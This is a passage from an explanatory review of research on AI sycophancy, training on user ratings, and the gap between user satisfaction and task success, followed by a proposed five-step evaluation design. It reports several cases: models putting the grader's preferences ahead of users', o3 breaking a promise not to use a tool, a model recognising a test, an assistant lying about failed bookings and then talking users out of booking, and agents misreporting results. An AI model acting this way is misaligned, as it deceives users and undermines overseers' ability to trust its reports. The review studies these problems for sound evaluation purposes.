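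The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users would, because the researchers had instructed the simulated users to do so. In a real case the following spring, users' ratings seem to have pushed an updated OpenAI model towards flattery, though OpenAI's account doesn't mention targeting vulnerable users. Micah Carroll worked on both this experiment and the critique of Wen's, and the critique accepts that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

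### How people rate flattery, and what they decide

Training on user approval can teach a model to flatter only if people rate flattering answers higher, and several experiments suggest that they do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed their actions or didn't. People who talked to the affirming model trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the rise in rated quality at about 9%.

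In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three unlabeled assistants, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

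More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 398 people each use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy or get comments on their emails. People rated a version told to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But two versions told to be sycophantic did no better than one without special instructions. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people found a model less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual.

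These results are compatible if people like some validation and already get about as much as they want from ordinary assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, and they found that their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 others, with no clear trend towards more flattery in newer models. Developers who train on approval might end up at that level of flattery without intending to flatter anyone.

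The evidence on people's decisions also looks contradictory at first. After talking to the affirming model, Cheng's participants felt about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the other model, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market, asked which way they were leaning, then let some of them consult a model. The model gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who consulted the model ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who consulted nothing. On tasks with a right answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82% had expected the model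 to push people further apart.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with advice that didn't flatter, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. Flattering advice could easily be worse than unflattering advice but better than none, since it still contains facts the person hadn't considered. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic model did less to bring people together than their ordinary one, which fits this explanation. The subject probably matters too, because a person who asks about a stock forecast has little pride at stake, while one who describes a quarrel has already taken a side and is the model's only source on what happened.

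Both experiments measured people right after a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with the affirming assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. They also reported feeling better after their conversations, so a company that looked only at its users' ratings would have concluded that the assistant was working well.

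### Working for the grader

People's ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, but a model might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and provide it. This is hard to detect because a model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models false beliefs to test whether they followed the grader's preferences or users' preferences. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote code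 in the style their documents said the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users or between the grader and OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

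Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when honesty appeared to be rewarded. A tester who ran only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model.

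The experiment shows a problem for any test of whether an assistant understands what users want, because a model can pass by working out what the tester wants. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 wrote code in the users' preferred style because it had recognized the conflict between users and grader as a test. The grader in these documents was an automatic code checker, so the experiment doesn't show that chat assistants pursue users' approval in the same way.

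### What preference training adds, and which remedies worked

Developers use people's preferences because much of what makes an answer good is hard to put into a rule. Most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer, even though few could define a clear explanation. Gao and colleagues list summaries, question answering and general assistance among the tasks that developers have taught models this way. In their results, the true score rose before it fell. In the repaired version of Wen's experiment, a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. OpenAI still considers users' ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Complaints about search results are easier to trust than praise for much the same reason.

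Developers therefore have good reason to keep the method and look for ways to limit the damage. Researchers have measured the effects of several.

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward models and more comparisons | Gao and colleagues | Higher true scores |
| A penalty for moving far from the original model | Gao and colleagues | Much the same as stopping early |
| A correction for the length of answers | *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | No cure, and possibly harmful |
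| Rewards for correct answers instead of approved ones | Wen and colleagues | Better accuracy, and wrong answers misled people far less often |
| Full passages for the model and the reward model | Chandna and colleagues | Accuracy up from 49% to 72%, with other changes |
| Safety examples mixed into the training data | Williams and colleagues | Little reduction in harm, but better scores on safety tests |
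| A second model that removes harmful conversations from the training data | Williams and colleagues | Less harm in some settings, subtler manipulation in another |
| Instructions to put accuracy before agreement | Naveed and Fain | 81.9% accuracy when users pushed back, against 59.6% without them |

The remedies that based the reward on better information worked best. But a developer can reward correct answers only where someone can check them, as with a program or a question about a passage, and nobody can look up whether a person was right to quarrel with their sister.

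Filtering the training data can be used more widely, but it depends on the second model detecting the harm. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Safety examples may be worse than having none if they improve a model's test scores without changing how it treats vulnerable users, because the developer then has less reason to keep looking for harm.

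Højmark and colleagues also discuss inoculation prompting, which tries to narrow the gap between what the developer intends and what the grader rewards during training. They say earlier work found it only partly effective. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold a model back if testers had doubts, even when users rated it well. These changes address what went wrong, but they were still plans when OpenAI announced them, and its post reported no results.

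Telling the model to put accuracy first is the easiest remedy in the table to apply, since it needs no new training. It also made people like the assistant less, although the emails they wrote with its help were about as good as everyone else's. A company that judged the instruction by user satisfaction would probably remove it.

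## A worked design for measuring an assistant's grasp of intent

A company that doesn't want to rely on satisfaction alone can record what people want before they get an answer, then check whether they achieved it. The five-step design proposed here is one way to do this. It is not established practice, though evaluations from 2025 and 2026 include parts of it.

### Step 1: Record the goal before the answer

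Because outside judges don't know the need behind a request, the tester recruits people who are about to ask an assistant something for their own reasons, and collects three things before an answer can influence them:

1. The request, exactly as they would type it
2. Their goal, in their own words
3. A test of success that somebody could apply later

The request comes first because people who have just written out their goal would probably type a fuller request than usual.

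Our searcher types "ibuprofen side effects" and gives the goal as "decide whether to take some tonight". A good test of success is whether they reach a decision that a pharmacist who knows their medicines considers safe. But if the tester asks about blood pressure tablets at this point, the searcher will probably mention them to the assistant. The tester could instead collect medical details days earlier, in a long questionnaire. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, used an intake survey about people's lives and habits, presented as an eligibility check. A pharmacist could use such a questionnaire to finish writing the success test before the assistant replies.

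Published evaluations tend to have either real needs or a success test fixed in advance. *EverydayBench* (2026) has 77 everyday digital tasks with success criteria checked in pilot runs, but people wrote the tasks for the benchmark. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) used people's own work, first from 14 participants' web browsing and then from 205 people's screenshots, but relied on their opinions to judge the results.

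A medical study came closer to the proposed design, though the needs it gave participants were invented. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain scenarios such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what care to seek and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had already agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

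When researchers gave three language models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, and a control group using whatever they would normally use at home did better. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But a test that gave the models the full scenarios would have missed the problem.

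### Step 2: List the plausible readings

The assistant sees the request but not the recorded goal, so it's unfair to judge its decision only by whether it guessed that goal. The tester also needs to know what else the request could have meant, which intent-aware search measures take into account.

Suppose 100 people type "ibuprofen side effects". Their recorded goals show that 60 want the general list, 30 want to know whether ibuprofen is safe with another medicine, and 10 want to know whether it caused a symptom they already have. The three readings of the query get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weights should also reflect the context available to the assistant. If that includes a conversation from last week about blood pressure tablets, the second reading might get a weight of 0.8.

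Few requests recur often enough to count goals this way, so a model may have to propose the possible goals. In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, a model inferred weighted goals from people's screens, and the vast majority of participants rated its top goal accurate and useful. They could pick their most important goal from the model's top three, shown in random order, or write their own. People may accept a plausible suggestion that isn't quite what they had in mind, which is another reason to have them write down their goal before they see any suggestions.

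### Step 3: Score answers and questions on the same scale

A test that rewards every clarifying question encourages assistants to ask too many, so the tester should include a penalty for asking. The idea is older than language models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Eric Horvitz's principles for interactive systems, which included using dialogue to resolve uncertainty about a user's goals while considering the burden of that dialogue. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask and when they act.

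Suppose an answer scores 1 if it fully serves the reading the user intended and 0 if it misses it. An answer that covers the first two readings is longer and less specific, so it scores 0.8 if the user intended either one. Asking a question lowers the score by 0.15, but the user's reply lets the assistant give exactly the right answer.

- Answer the likeliest reading: 0.6 × 1 = 0.60
- Cover the two likeliest readings: (0.6 + 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.72
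- Ask first: 1 − 0.15 = 0.85

The assistant should ask. But if one reading had a weight of 0.95, answering it immediately would earn 0.95 and asking would still earn 0.85, so the assistant should answer.

The result also depends on what happens when someone can't answer the question or gets the wrong answer. The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

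| Assumption | Answer the likeliest reading | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| One person in five can't answer the question | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Missing the medicine reading costs 1 instead of earning 0 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Everyone who gets the wrong answer corrects the assistant, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Only half of them notice and correct it | 0.76 | 0.85 |

In the second row, people who can't answer the question get the reply that covers two readings. The last two rows matter most for our searcher. If people reliably notice a wrong guess, the assistant can answer first and let them correct it, but our searcher would read the list of side effects and not notice anything wrong.

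*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that makes this kind of calculation as it works. A language model proposes several possible intents and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's replies and asks a question only if the expected gain, after accounting for the burden of asking, is greater than that of acting at once. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

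When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often inferred that a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at deciding whether to ask, and generally asked less the longer they reasoned. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how often real people notice a wrong answer.

The penalty of 0.15 is invented, and a tester has to justify whatever figure they use. In one experiment, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied no penalty to messages up to a word limit. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily until, at twice the limit, the penalty for a single message equalled the score for a perfect answer. A tester could instead set the figure by timing people's replies or asking how many questions they would put up with.

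### Step 4: Record satisfaction and success separately

Like the lawyers who used STAIRS, satisfied users may have missed something important, so the tester asks each person whether they are satisfied and separately applies the success test from the first step. Suppose 80 of 100 users are satisfied, 60 succeed, and 50 are both satisfied and successful. After the company updates the assistant, 90 of another 100 users are satisfied, 55 succeed, and 52 are both.

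| Outcome | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and succeeded | 50 | 52 |
| Satisfied but failed | 30 | 38 |
| Succeeded but not satisfied | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 7 |

Satisfaction rose by ten points while success fell by five, and the number of satisfied users whose task had failed rose from 30 to 38. Fewer users succeeded without being satisfied, perhaps because the new version told them unwelcome things less often.

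The tester should also compare the failure rate among satisfied users with the rate among all users. Before the update, 30 of the 80 satisfied users failed, or 37.5%, compared with 40% of all users. Satisfaction was therefore a very weak indicator of whether a user had succeeded.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, made the same comparison at Amazon, using AI agents that served simulated shop and airline customers. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing how the tasks had turned out. They rated 40 satisfying, but the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so the ratings were no use for judging success. Among conversations with deliberately weakened agents, the one with the highest rating had broken off mid-task.

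These raters read other people's conversations, and the customers weren't real. Bodhwani and colleagues also studied mathematics tutoring. There, 12 of the 31 sessions that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended with a wrong answer. In Bean's medical study, people who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they were no better at choosing what care to seek and worse at naming relevant conditions.

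User satisfaction can also differ from task success in the other direction. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, found that some users were dissatisfied even though the agent had fully completed the task. Others thought a failed task was done, sometimes because the agent had misreported the result.

But ratings sometimes follow success. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) analysed about 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guided people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. People who finished a task gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05. Ratings had a weak positive correlation (0.26) with progress through the task. A cook can see whether dinner is ready, but an airline customer can't tell from a polite message whether the booking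 has changed.

A hundred users per version are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for a real decision. With groups that small, chance alone typically moves the difference in success rates by about seven points, so a five-point fall could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 1,500 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

### Step 5: Check the cheap measure against the costly one

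A company won't follow 3,000 people every time it makes a small change, so it needs a cheaper measure for daily use, such as simulated users or a model that judges transcripts. It should periodically apply both measures to the same versions of the assistant, much as Cooper proposed with his validation experiments.

Bean and colleagues ran this kind of check by replacing their participants with simulated patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores across scenarios were also unrelated to real people's scores, so testing with simulated patients couldn't even show which scenarios would give real people trouble.

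The Amazon study had better results with a model as judge. The judge was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions as well as the conversation. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall, and its ranking of 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their real success. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten percentage points apart, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Averaging four judges produced just as many mistakes. Leaving pairs unranked when the judge's scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs.

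So a company can use this low-effort measure to reject a bad version, but shouldn't use it to choose between two good ones. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the more demanding check when something changes, such as the judge, the simulated users or the group of agents being compared, rather than at fixed dates. A company might reasonably do both, since its users can change without anyone noticing.

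The company should also keep the costly measure out of training, because optimizing for a score can raise it without improving what it was meant to measure. Choosing between versions by the costly measure can cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the company tests 20 equally good versions on 1,500 users each. Each success rate will typically be off by about 1.3 points, and the highest will look about 2.4 points better than it is. Choosing a version by other means and then testing only that version, with new participants, would be safer. Because participants' requests come from ordinary life, the assistant may be less likely to recognize that it is being tested.

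### Expense and privacy

A large company can afford to pay participants. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though they also needed seven doctors. Akbulut and colleagues paid 992 people $20 an hour for an intake survey and five daily sessions, plus a $4 bonus. At about 26 minutes each, the survey and sessions cost about $56 per person including the bonus, or $55,000 altogether.

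The proposed design might take 36 minutes of each person's time, including a short follow-up. At $20 an hour, 3,000 people would cost $36,000. Having a pharmacist or other expert spend five minutes on each outcome would add 250 hours. The total would probably still be much less than the STAIRS study cost. By comparison, the judge in the Amazon study cost about $0.60 per decision.

It may be harder to reach people at the moment they have a real need. Offering payment encourages some to invent one, and an invented need has no consequences for researchers to check. A company could invite a random sample of its own users just after they type a request and before the answer appears, but the delay would irritate people in a hurry.

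The design also requires private information, since nobody can check our searcher's decision without knowing what tablets they take. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) kept all conversations in the institute's own secure storage and told participants so before they agreed to take part. Akbulut and colleagues let participants have their data permanently removed after learning what the study was about. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) asked only at the end for permission to collect conversations, because people may write differently if they know someone will read their messages.

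A tester could also delete the medical details and keep only whether the person succeeded, but then nobody could find out why the assistant failed. Even with good safeguards, people with the most sensitive needs are probably the least likely to take part, so the results may not apply to them.

Testers also have a duty to protect participants. If our searcher decides to take the ibuprofen, the tester should record the decision and then immediately tell the searcher about the risk, even though this makes it impossible to observe what would have happened without the warning.

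### Needs that form during the conversation

If we record the goal in advance, we assume that people already have one, but the librarians' clients in Taylor's study often worked out what they wanted while talking. Our searcher might start by asking about ibuprofen and end up wanting to know what else would help with the pain. An assistant that suggested paracetamol would deserve credit.

The tester can keep the original goal, let people add a revised one at the end, and report how well the assistant met each. It also matters who suggested the change. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) gave people a tool that listed the goals in their conversation with an AI and showed when each requirement had appeared and who had introduced it. The study then asked them whether they had already known these goals were part of the conversation. The same question would help separate goals that people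 discovered themselves from those the assistant added without their noticing.

A tester who accepted every revised goal could reward manipulation. This happened in the booking experiment, where the assistant learned to talk people out of their trips. Asking people again a few days later would show whether they still preferred the new goal.

### When the goal and well-being diverge

Some conflicts that look like this are between what a person asks for and their goal. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated users, describes tutors that gave the correct answer to students who had asked to work it out themselves. If a student writes "learn to do this alone" as their goal, the success test can detect that failure.

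A person can also achieve their goal and end up worse off. Someone who wants to win an argument with their partner may succeed but damage the relationship. The tester shouldn't count this as a failure to understand the request, but should measure well-being separately, some time after the conversation and against a comparison group.

Luettgau's trial shows why the comparison group matters. The researchers had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about their health, career or relationships and the rest about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but overall this group was no better off than the hobby group. Without that comparison, the assistant would have looked successful, because people who followed its advice had gained more in well-being than people who didn't. The same difference appeared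 in the hobby group.

Other follow-ups have found benefits. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.8 points on average, compared with 7.3 in the control group. The advantage was larger after seven days, so the timing of the follow-up affects how useful an assistant appears.

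Waiting longer also means losing participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the AI companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 37.1% completed the second survey, and the researchers had to correct statistically for possible differences between them and the rest. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, partly by raising the pay from £12 to £18 an hour for the second session. A few weeks is therefore a practical interval for most requests, though our searcher's decision about ibuprofen could be checked the next morning.
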